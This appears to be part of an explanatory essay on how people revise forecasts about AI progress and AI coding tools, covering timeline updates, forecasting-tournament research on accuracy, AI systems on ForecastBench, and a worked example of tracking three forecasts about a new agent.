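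Cotra's other forecasts held up better than the title of her March post suggests. In January she had also given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports her assessment in August that three of the easier tasks had been done or probably had, including solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. At most one of the harder tasks had been done, and no AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests. The one possible success was writing a research paper good enough for a top mathematics journal, which was ambiguous because agents explain their proofs badly.

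A calibrated forecaster would expect about four of the first five and one of the second five by December, so with four months left Cotra's count was close to what she had predicted. She still judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% sooner than she had expected, mostly because of mathematics. She decided not to automatically raise her probabilities for much more extreme outcomes, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which are easier for AI.

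### Two years of changing dates

The AI Futures Project's writers have moved their forecasts both earlier and later, and have published most of the changes. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland gave AI a 50% chance of matching top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Most of the dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

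| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason they gave for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | (*AI 2027* published) |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to their model; a talk with another forecaster |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished new model |
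| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

In November 2026 the project's writers gave the whole group's range as a 35–65% chance before 2028, which put Kokotajlo back near his original estimate.

Many others made the same swing. The podcaster Wiblin (2026) describes how people came to expect very powerful AI much sooner in early 2025, when OpenAI's first reasoning models came out, and then, in the second half of the year, later than they had before the swing. One cause was that AI did not improve as fast as some had thought it might. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote in August that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. Horizons were doubling faster than in 2024, about every 135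 days instead of every 185, but there had been no large jump. Kokotajlo moved his date to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt. This resembles the earlier example of a forecast with a deadline.

The group next moved its forecast later mostly because it rebuilt its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A significant part of the difference was that the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

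In April 2026 they moved back, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. METR's newer data led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one. Cotra had changed her forecast a month earlier because of the same model. Both reversals relied partly on one measurement, which had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a reader who treated them as separate confirmations would have counted that measurement twice.

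The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect that in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress, a company will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human ones. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this a 50% chance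 of happening before 2029.

In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed their dates back partly because they assumed AI would not speed up research much for some years. METR's estimate contradicted that assumption eleven months later. They reversed mainly because they had misjudged how much AI was already speeding up research, which nobody outside the companies could easily see. They had already corrected their estimate of the speedup for early 2025.

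Whether they changed their minds too much depends on how strong METR's estimate is as evidence. Someone who relied only on the model's 4% probability of a 1.7-fold speedup would reach even odds only if the estimate were 24 times as likely with such a speedup as without one. That is a lot to expect from an estimate whose range extends down to an AI speedup of only about 1.2. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it.

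But the authors had never fully believed their model. They also extrapolated several other trends, most of which pointed to late 2027 or the first half of 2028. Some of those trends came from Anthropic's reports about its own staff and work, so they are not fully independent of METR's assessment or of one another.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accused people who changed their forecasts of having ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace, and said they should have made many of these changes months earlier. He agrees with the direction of the changes but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting. His charge that they ignored evidence is only partly fair. A company that is raising money has a reason to report fast progress even if it isn't happening, so its claims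 are fairly weak evidence. The same conclusion is stronger evidence when it comes from an outside group that has examined the company's internal evidence.

Newspapers made the authors' earlier change look bigger than it was. In early 2026 several reported that the date had slipped from 2027 to the 2030s, but they were comparing the single year the authors had thought most likely with a median. The two can be far apart when some of the probability lies in a long tail. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will more likely than not come after 2029. Kokotajlo's own median moved by less than three years. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to this effect to *AI 2027* in November 2025, seven months after publishing the scenario.

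### When the costs arrive later

The engineer in the last row of the table became more skeptical after using a tool for longer. Cal Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes two messages from the engineer. In January he wrote that Claude Code had changed his job overnight, and that a task that once would have taken him a week now took two days. Months later he wrote that features he had built with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had told him he would lose his job if there was a third crash. He now writes most of his code by hand and uses AI for narrow tasks such as tests and throwaway scripts.

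The agent was no worse than before, but the engineer had learned something he couldn't have learned in his first weeks, because the tool saves time immediately and its faults appear later. He found it hard to understand code he hadn't written, and easy to skip checking it when everyone was trying to work faster. Almost anyone's early experience with such a tool will be favorable, so people should give it less weight than it seems to deserve.

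His new practice may be right for him even if the agent saved time overall. If he did ten tasks and saved three days on each, as he originally estimated, he gained 30 days. The two crashes would cancel that gain only if each lost him 15 working days. But he would have lost his job over another crash, while his employer got most of the benefit of the extra speed.

Readers' comments on Newport's article suggest that the kind of project matters. One programmer had loved Claude Code while building something new, then used it on a complicated program for reinsurance contracts and had to redo most of the work. Another has built new products with it all year without trouble, and has a second AI system review the code. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed down developers working on large projects they knew well. A third commenter spent several days reviewing an agent's repair to a bug,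 got it through a strict review by colleagues, and a week later could barely explain it to the manager. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment on an article critical of AI coding, but the last one suggests a problem that timing a single job would miss.

### Whose reversals become visible

Reversals can look far more common than they are, because people who never changed their minds seldom write about it. Suppose that of 1,000 programmers, 600 doubt coding agents and 400 like them. Over a year, 200 of the doubters and 40 of the enthusiasts change their minds. If one in five of the people who changed their minds writes about it, and one in a hundred of the others does, there will be 48 posts from people who reversed and about 8 from people who didn't. About 86% of the posts would describe a reversal, although only 24% of the programmers reversed.

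Public posts can also misrepresent which way people changed their minds. In this example, five doubters are won over for every enthusiast who is disappointed. If disappointed enthusiasts are less willing to write, and only one in twenty does, there will be 40 posts from converts and 2 from the disappointed, a ratio of twenty to one. Newport's engineer, who is unnamed in the article, had good reason to keep quiet in public because his boss already thought his work careless. But writers known for doubting AI will hear from more people like him, so the mix of reversals someone reads about depends heavily on whom they follow.

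Fame also affects which reversals people hear about. Karpathy's change of mind made news because he is well known in the field and had said something quotable in October. A programmer who thought agents were fairly useful in October and more useful in January would have drawn no attention, though her forecasts might have been better. People who don't change their minds also get little attention. Mowshowitz notes that many skeptics remained after METR's November report.

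Scoring everyone's forecasts, including those of people who never announced a change, is a partial check. Todd did this for 18 months of forecasts and found that most groups had underestimated AI. The best-known converts had thus made the same kind of error as people who wrote no such posts. His count doesn't measure how many individuals reversed, or how suddenly.

A forecaster can go wrong by correcting for selection. In 2021 Lifland put his median for transformative AI at about 2060, partly because he gave less weight to the views of people who work on AI, reasoning that they are more likely than others to expect it soon. A year later he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his median to about 2050. By April 2025 it was 2031. The people whose views he had discounted were an unusual group, but he could not tell from that whether their arguments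 were wrong.

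## Which practices make predictions steadier and more accurate?

A forecast that never changes is perfectly steady but may be wrong the whole time. For example, two managers might each start by giving a product a 20% chance of going on sale by the end of the year. One stays at 20%, while the other follows the news and says 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% in successive quarters. If the product appears in late December, the steady manager's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.64 and the other's is 0.29. If it doesn't appear, the steady manager scores 0.04 and the other 0.34. Steadiness helps only when it prevents reactions to noise, so the test of any practice is whether it makes forecasts more accurate.

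### Small steps and good first guesses

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues looked for the habits of accurate forecasters in the world-politics tournament where Augenblick and Rabin had found excess movement. Over four years, volunteers made more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the 2013 German election. The main analysis covered 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The researchers measured how often each person revised a forecast, by how many points, and how often the person re-entered the same number. They measured these habits on half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so a lucky run on a few questions could not produce a link between the two.

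The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 points between them. The table splits forecasters at the median for number of forecasts and for size of change. The tournament used Brier's original scale, so its scores here and below are half the published ones.

| Typical revisions | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Large and rare | 164 | 0.216 |
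| Small and rare | 94 | 0.197 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.187 |
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.146 |

People who often re-entered their previous prediction did slightly worse than others. The link was weak, and after the researchers accounted for scores on intelligence and knowledge tests, it could have been due to chance.

Small revisions and frequent revisions were both associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who made frequent revisions had first forecasts no better than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much better, probably because they kept up with events. They logged in more and clicked on more news links.

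Atanasov and colleagues tested whether smaller revisions would improve accuracy by recalculating everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% worse. Larger ones made them about 0.3% better, and about two-thirds of the forecasters would have gained from them. Small revisions were therefore a sign of a good starting forecast, and people who start with a bad one make their forecasts worse by copying them.

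This can be true even though the same forecasters moved too much, if many of their first forecasts were far off. Suppose someone gives each of ten unrelated events a 10% chance, and four of them happen. When she learns the answers, her movement (the sum of squared changes) averages 0.33 per question, but her initial uncertainty was only 0.09. She has moved more than three times as much as she should have expected to, yet every change brought her forecast to the correct answer. Making smaller corrections would only leave her wrong for longer, so she needs better first forecasts.

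### What an hour of training did

Because the forecasters chose their own habits, the comparisons above can't show what would happen to someone who adopted them. The organizers assigned training at random, which avoids this problem. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. Some forecasters took a module of about 45 minutes on reasoning with probabilities, and others took none. Everyone then forecast for eight to ten months.

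Lower scores are better. In the first year, among people working alone, the untrained scored 0.22 in the first week of a question and 0.155 in its last week, while the trained scored 0.20 and 0.145. Over the four years of the tournament, the trained group's scores were 6% to 12% better, depending on the year. That gain is modest, roughly what a forecaster would get by saying 71% or 72% instead of 70% about things that then happened.

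The module taught people to look for similar past cases, average conflicting estimates and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, by Atanasov in Scientific American, gives the example of two polls, one showing a person's preferred candidate ahead and the other showing him behind. The training told people to average the polls, whereas they would usually believe the one they like and dismiss the other.

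The training did not tell people to make smaller revisions, but trained people's revisions were 12% smaller, at 19 points instead of 22. They also revised about 15% more often, though that difference could have been due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the training's benefit, with an interval from 9% to 55%. This estimate is less certain than the benefit, because the organizers randomly assigned the training but not the size of people's revisions. If training improved people's first forecasts, their revisions would have been smaller even if revision size did not contribute to the benefit.

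Warning mirror tracers about their bias hardly improved their predictions, but the tournament training helped. One likely reason is that the warning gave only the direction of the error, while a step such as "find ten similar cases and count" produces a number.

Training also reduced overconfidence without removing it. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters in general were well calibrated except when they claimed certainty. Early forecasts of 100% came true only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made shortly before a question closed. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to people not updating their forecasts after they became certain.

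### Written forecasts and base rates

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues argue in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that a shared scoring system shows who is accurate and on which topics. To be scored, a forecast has to be written down, because people tend to misremember what they expected. It also needs a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. One tournament question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or a confidence vote, or otherwise leave office before January 1, 2012. That wording covers every way he could leave office, so people who disagree about Italian politics would still agree on the answer. The forecast "This tool will be useful by the summer" has no rule for what counts as useful, so whoever made it can claim to be right whatever happens.

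It is less certain that writing forecasts down makes people more accurate. Mellers and colleagues point out that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors are well calibrated and repeatedly get quick, unambiguous results. But people who are good at judging odds may also be more likely to take up bridge or betting. In the tournament, coming back for another year did not by itself improve scores. People who made more forecasts per question did better, but they may have been more diligent. The safest claim is that written forecasts let people find out how wrong they usually are, which they need to know before they can correct for it.

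The evidence for using base rates is a little stronger. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters marked which of ten principles from their training they had used for each forecast. Comparing the question with similar past cases was the only principle clearly associated with better scores. But forecasters chose when to use it, so they may have tended to use it on questions with obvious precedents.

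A good base rate can still lead to a bad score. On September 1, 2011, the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, which was how often such clashes had happened in past four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. If the risk was the same every day, a 20% forecast should have fallen to about 4% by December 11. That day, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. The trained teams had probably still reasoned better, but a single outcome can't show that.

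Choosing past cases to base a prediction on is harder when a technology is changing. The experts who forecast the results of METR's 2025 trial could draw on earlier studies of AI coding tools, but few of those studies involved developers like the ones in the trial.

### Considering the opposite

When people have already formed a view, asking them to consider the opposite possibility reduces bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which does little. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports this result from two experiments. In one, people judged new evidence on a social issue, and in the other they tested an impression of someone's personality. Materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice also reduced bias, without any instruction.

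A similar exercise can lower overconfidence. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes an experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people chose between two answers to a question and said how sure they were. Those who first had to think of evidence against their answer were less sure.

Considering the opposite may improve predictions simply by moving them toward the middle, which limits its value. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people who do the exercise may split the difference between the two possibilities, or may just feel less certain and choose something in the middle. Either shift can happen whether or not the evidence supports it. Suppose a skeptic gives each of a series of new tools a 10% chance of being useful, and the exercise raises her estimate to 25%. Her Brier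 score improves if more than 17.5% of the tools turn out to be useful, and worsens if fewer do. The exercise will therefore usually help overconfident people, but not someone who was right to be at 10%.

The effects of considering the opposite are also not always large. In an experiment on how people rate suppliers, participants who had seen a high starting score and then considered the opposite put the chance of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% for those who had only seen the high score (*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*). That difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, and the two groups' ratings of the supplier's service barely differed.

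### Ranges that are wide enough

People's 90% ranges are usually too narrow, and Haran and colleagues proposed a way to widen them. To predict next month's temperature, for example, a person divides 100% probability among intervals that cover the whole scale (below 40°F, 40–49, 50–59 and so on). The researchers then calculate the 90% range from those probabilities.

In the first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the high temperature one month ahead. Their ordinary 90% ranges contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, and the ranges worked out from intervals contained it 88% of the time. The ranges worked out from intervals were also wider, at about 32 degrees compared with 24. In a second experiment, on Washington, the ordinary ranges contained the actual temperature 29% of the time and those worked out from intervals 74%. The method helped a great deal in both experiments,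 but the second group was still well short of 90%.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the form was widening the ranges. A person given nine boxes may put a few percent in each because that seems to be expected, even in boxes for outcomes she thinks are impossible. In two of their studies, more than 60% of the people who had just marked which outcomes were possible then gave some probability to outcomes they had left unmarked.

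Hu and Simmons tested the boxes without asking for ranges, in ten preregistered studies, whose analysis was fixed in advance. People predicted the results of football games or the preferences of other participants, and a randomly chosen group then filled in the boxes, spreading probability across the possible outcomes. Afterwards everyone said how likely their original prediction was to be right, or nearly right. Hu and Simmons expected the boxes to lower confidence, but filling them in usually raised it slightly, and the participants were already overconfident. Most people put most of the probability close to their own guess, and seeing it there seems to have reassured them.

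The two sets of results are consistent, because a person can give a wider range while feeling surer of her best guess. Someone who needs a range for planning, such as the earliest and latest dates by which a team might master a new program, will probably get a better one from the boxes. Any extra confidence she feels afterwards isn't evidence that her best guess is accurate. When Hu and Simmons asked follow-up questions, many of the people who had become less confident said they had noticed an outcome they hadn't thought of before. This suggests that looking for one specific, plausible way to be wrong is more useful than going through every possibility.

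### Asking other people

Averaging several people's forecasts improves on the typical one, and this is a matter of arithmetic. Three colleagues say there is a 20%, a 50% and an 80% chance that their team will still use a tool next year, and the team does. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25. The gap of 0.06 is exactly the variance of the three forecasts:

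average of the scores = score of the average + variance of the forecasts.

The gap would have been the same if the team had dropped the tool. The more people disagree, the more accurate the average is compared with the typical person. The average doesn't always beat the best person, and the colleague who said 80% did better than it. Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as the low probabilities that both superforecasters and experts gave to the AI results in the 2022 tournament.

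Discussion can also make predictions more accurate. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25. Among untrained people in the first year, scores in the last week of a question were 0.155 for those alone, 0.15 for those who saw the spread, and 0.11 for teams (lower is better). The team effect was much larger than the effect of training. The teams also received instruction in how to question one another's evidence, so the effect wasn't due to talking alone. Team members who posted more comments were more accurate.

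The superforecasters, whom the organizers put in their own teams in the second year, did far better still, at 0.035 in the last week. That figure reflects talent, teamwork and effort together. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams.

Working in teams can also make people think alike, and averaging predictions helps only when they differ. It therefore makes sense for everyone to write down a number before the team talks.

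### Timing jobs chosen by a coin flip

To learn how much time a tool saves her, a person has to produce better evidence, because the evidence she already sees is too weak for better reasoning to give her the answer. She can use Becker and colleagues' method on her own. Before each job, she estimates how long it would take by hand, then flips a coin to decide whether to use the tool, and records how long the job takes.

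*Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) describes a programmer who did this for six weeks. The tasks done with AI took a median of 21% longer, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The programmer calculated that it would take another four months of data to tell whether AI was helping or hurting.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose job lengths typically vary by a factor of two in either direction. If a tool halves the time a job takes, about 16 jobs are enough for the saving to be twice as large as the typical chance error. If it saves a fifth, the same standard requires about 150 jobs. Estimating each job beforehand cuts that to about 100, if the estimates are as good as those of METR's developers, because the estimates account for some of the difference between long and short jobs. At two hours a job, 100 jobs is five weeks of full-time work. So a personal test can quickly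 rule a very large effect in or out. The programmer above could already say that AI was not doubling anyone's speed on that work, which is useful to know when other people are claiming tenfold gains.

The tool may also change during the test. A participant in METR's trial was struck by how much more capable the models had become within months of taking part (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*). If a test runs for half a year and always uses the newest version, its result combines several versions and may not be accurate for any of them.

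The other danger is leaving out of the test the jobs one least wants to do by hand, which spoiled METR's follow-up. A person testing herself can reduce this danger by listing the week's jobs on Monday and flipping the coin for all of them at once. If she won't do some of them by hand, she can leave those out, say so, and claim a result only for the rest.

### AI systems as a second opinion

AI systems now forecast well enough to be worth consulting. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test, takes some questions from data series such as share prices and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first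 to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. In a preliminary ranking that used only the data questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". It means that two equally good forecasters could easily differ by as much as the observed gap through chance alone. The probability of such a gap was 41% for Cassi's system and about 15% for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so there was some sign that the latter were still behind.

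Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections can be checked. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with systems that answer questions now. The institute lists this as a caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026. Good Judgment adds that its forecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to how they normally work. Mellers and colleagues found that teams beat individuals by a wide margin, which supports that objection.

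Good Judgment also doubts that the systems forecast independently. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. This matters to anyone asking whether AI has good judgment, but less to a user whose question a market covers, because a copy of the market price is a good forecast. However, she could have looked up the price herself, and no market covers a question such as whether her own team will keep using a program.

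The company's other evidence is a Financial Times comparison on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system relied heavily on the market's forecasts and did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters consistently beat the market on such decisions, and that before the September 2025 rate cut they stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The gain on that one event was tiny, since a forecast of 92% scores 0.006, where zero is perfect. Forecasting 100% is also risky, given how often the tournament's early forecasts of 100% were wrong.

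Matching superforecasters would be only weak evidence that an AI system can answer questions about AI itself, because superforecasters have been among the least accurate groups on those questions. ForecastBench results also don't show how well a system predicts a particular person's learning or time savings. For now, the best use of a system's forecast is probably to average it with others. A user can write down her own forecast first, so that the system's answer doesn't influence it, and then ask the system for a numerical forecast, the past cases it used, and the most likely way she could be wrong.

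### Which of this evidence concerns technology

Of these practices, only timing randomly chosen jobs comes from studies of AI tools. Averaging forecasts has some support, since the 2022 tournament included questions on AI and climate technology. Extending a trend, the usual way to get a base rate for a technology, also has some support, because the tournament's median forecast did not beat it. The evidence for training, team discussion and small, frequent revisions comes from forecasts of world politics. Researchers tested two other methods, considering the opposite and the interval method, on social issues, personality, trivia, weather, sports and other people's tastes.

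Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to settings where large shifts are common, such as drug trials, in which data become public in a few highly informative steps. Their questions did cover sudden events such as the Arab Spring, and their results held whether or not a question ended in a change from the status quo. But news about AI models arrives more like drug trial data than like most political news, with little for months and then a release that settles several questions in a week. A good forecaster of AI may therefore make some large revisions, and an organization that chose advisers because they made small ones might choose people who weren't following the news.

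Practices carry over most safely when they don't depend on how fast the subject changes. Two examples are the arithmetic of averaging and writing a forecast down with a date.

### Three forecasts for a new tool

A worked example shows how the practices fit together. Some evidence supports each part of the routine, but nobody appears to have tested the whole.

On January 11, a technical writer starts using an AI agent to draft release notes, which are short summaries for customers of what has changed in a program. She writes three forecasts, about her own learning, the benefit now, and where the technology is heading, instead of deciding whether the agent is "good".

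| | What she predicts | Starting probability | Sign to look for | Chance of the sign if the forecast will come true / if it won't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | The last five drafts she makes before June 30 will need less than 15 minutes of correction on average | 60% | Correction time falls by at least a quarter when her number of drafts doubles | 70% / 35% |
| Present benefit | Over 36 jobs assigned by coin flip before June 30, those done with the agent will take at least 20% less time, relative to her advance estimates | 30% | The agent is ahead in the latest 12 jobs | 80% / 50% |
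| Technology | By December 31, a version on sale will update the company's 200-page manual from a list of changes with at most five errors | 25% | A new version updates one test chapter without an error | 80% / 10% |

The first two starting probabilities are base rates from her last ten new tools. She became fluent in six of them within six months, and three saved her a fifth of her time. For the third, she had kept a list of ten jobs that such agents couldn't do a year ago. They can now do two, so she wrote 20%. Two colleagues estimated 10% and 40%, an AI system gave 30%, and the average of the four is 25%.

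She wrote down the last column before seeing any results. The numbers are guesses, but if she had chosen them afterwards, her hopes could have influenced them. She set reviews for the end of February and the end of April, and made a rule to test any new version within a week of its release.

Her first morning goes badly, and she spends an hour correcting one draft. She doesn't change her learning forecast, because the sign she chose to watch for is improvement, and one measurement can't show that. The mirror tracers made their worst forecasts at about this point.

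By the end of February she has made ten drafts. The first five needed 40 minutes of correction on average and the next five needed 27, a fall of about a third. This result is twice as likely if she is going to reach her target as if she isn't, so her odds double from 3:2 to 3:1 and she raises her forecast from 60% to 75%. The agent was behind in the first 12 timed jobs. That result has a 20% chance if the forecast will come true and a 50% chance if it won't, a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so she lowers that forecast from 30% to 15%. No new version has appeared and ten months remain instead of nearly twelve, so she lowers the technology forecast from 25% to 22%.

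In April a new version comes out and updates the test chapter without an error. By the end of the month she has made 20 drafts, and the last five needed 20 minutes each. She had kept using the old version for the second 12 timed jobs so that the test wouldn't mix two tools, and the agent was ahead in those jobs.

| | January | End of February | End of April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 60% | 75% | 86% |
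| Present benefit | 30% | 15% | 22% |
| Technology | 25% | 22% | 69% |

The technology forecast jumps 47 points in one review, which is justified because she had judged the sign eight times as likely if the forecast was right. The jump depends heavily on that judgment, and if she had thought the sign only twice as likely, the forecast would have risen only to 36%. The forecast of present benefit has hardly moved in four months, because 24 jobs are little evidence about a time saving of a fifth. If she had kept only one overall opinion of the agent, the success in April would probably have convinced her that it was already saving her time.

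On June 30 her last five drafts had needed 14 minutes each, so the learning forecast came true. Her April forecast scores 0.02, and her January one would have scored 0.16. The agent saved 9% on the 36 timed jobs, less than the 20% threshold she had set, so the second forecast was false. The April version scores 0.05 and the January version 0.09. She enters both forecasts in a log of every tool she tries, and after a few dozen forecasts she will be able to check her calibration.

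On July 1 she starts a new count of timed jobs with the new version. Three of her last eleven tools have now saved her a fifth of her time, so she initially puts the chance that this version will do the same at 27%.
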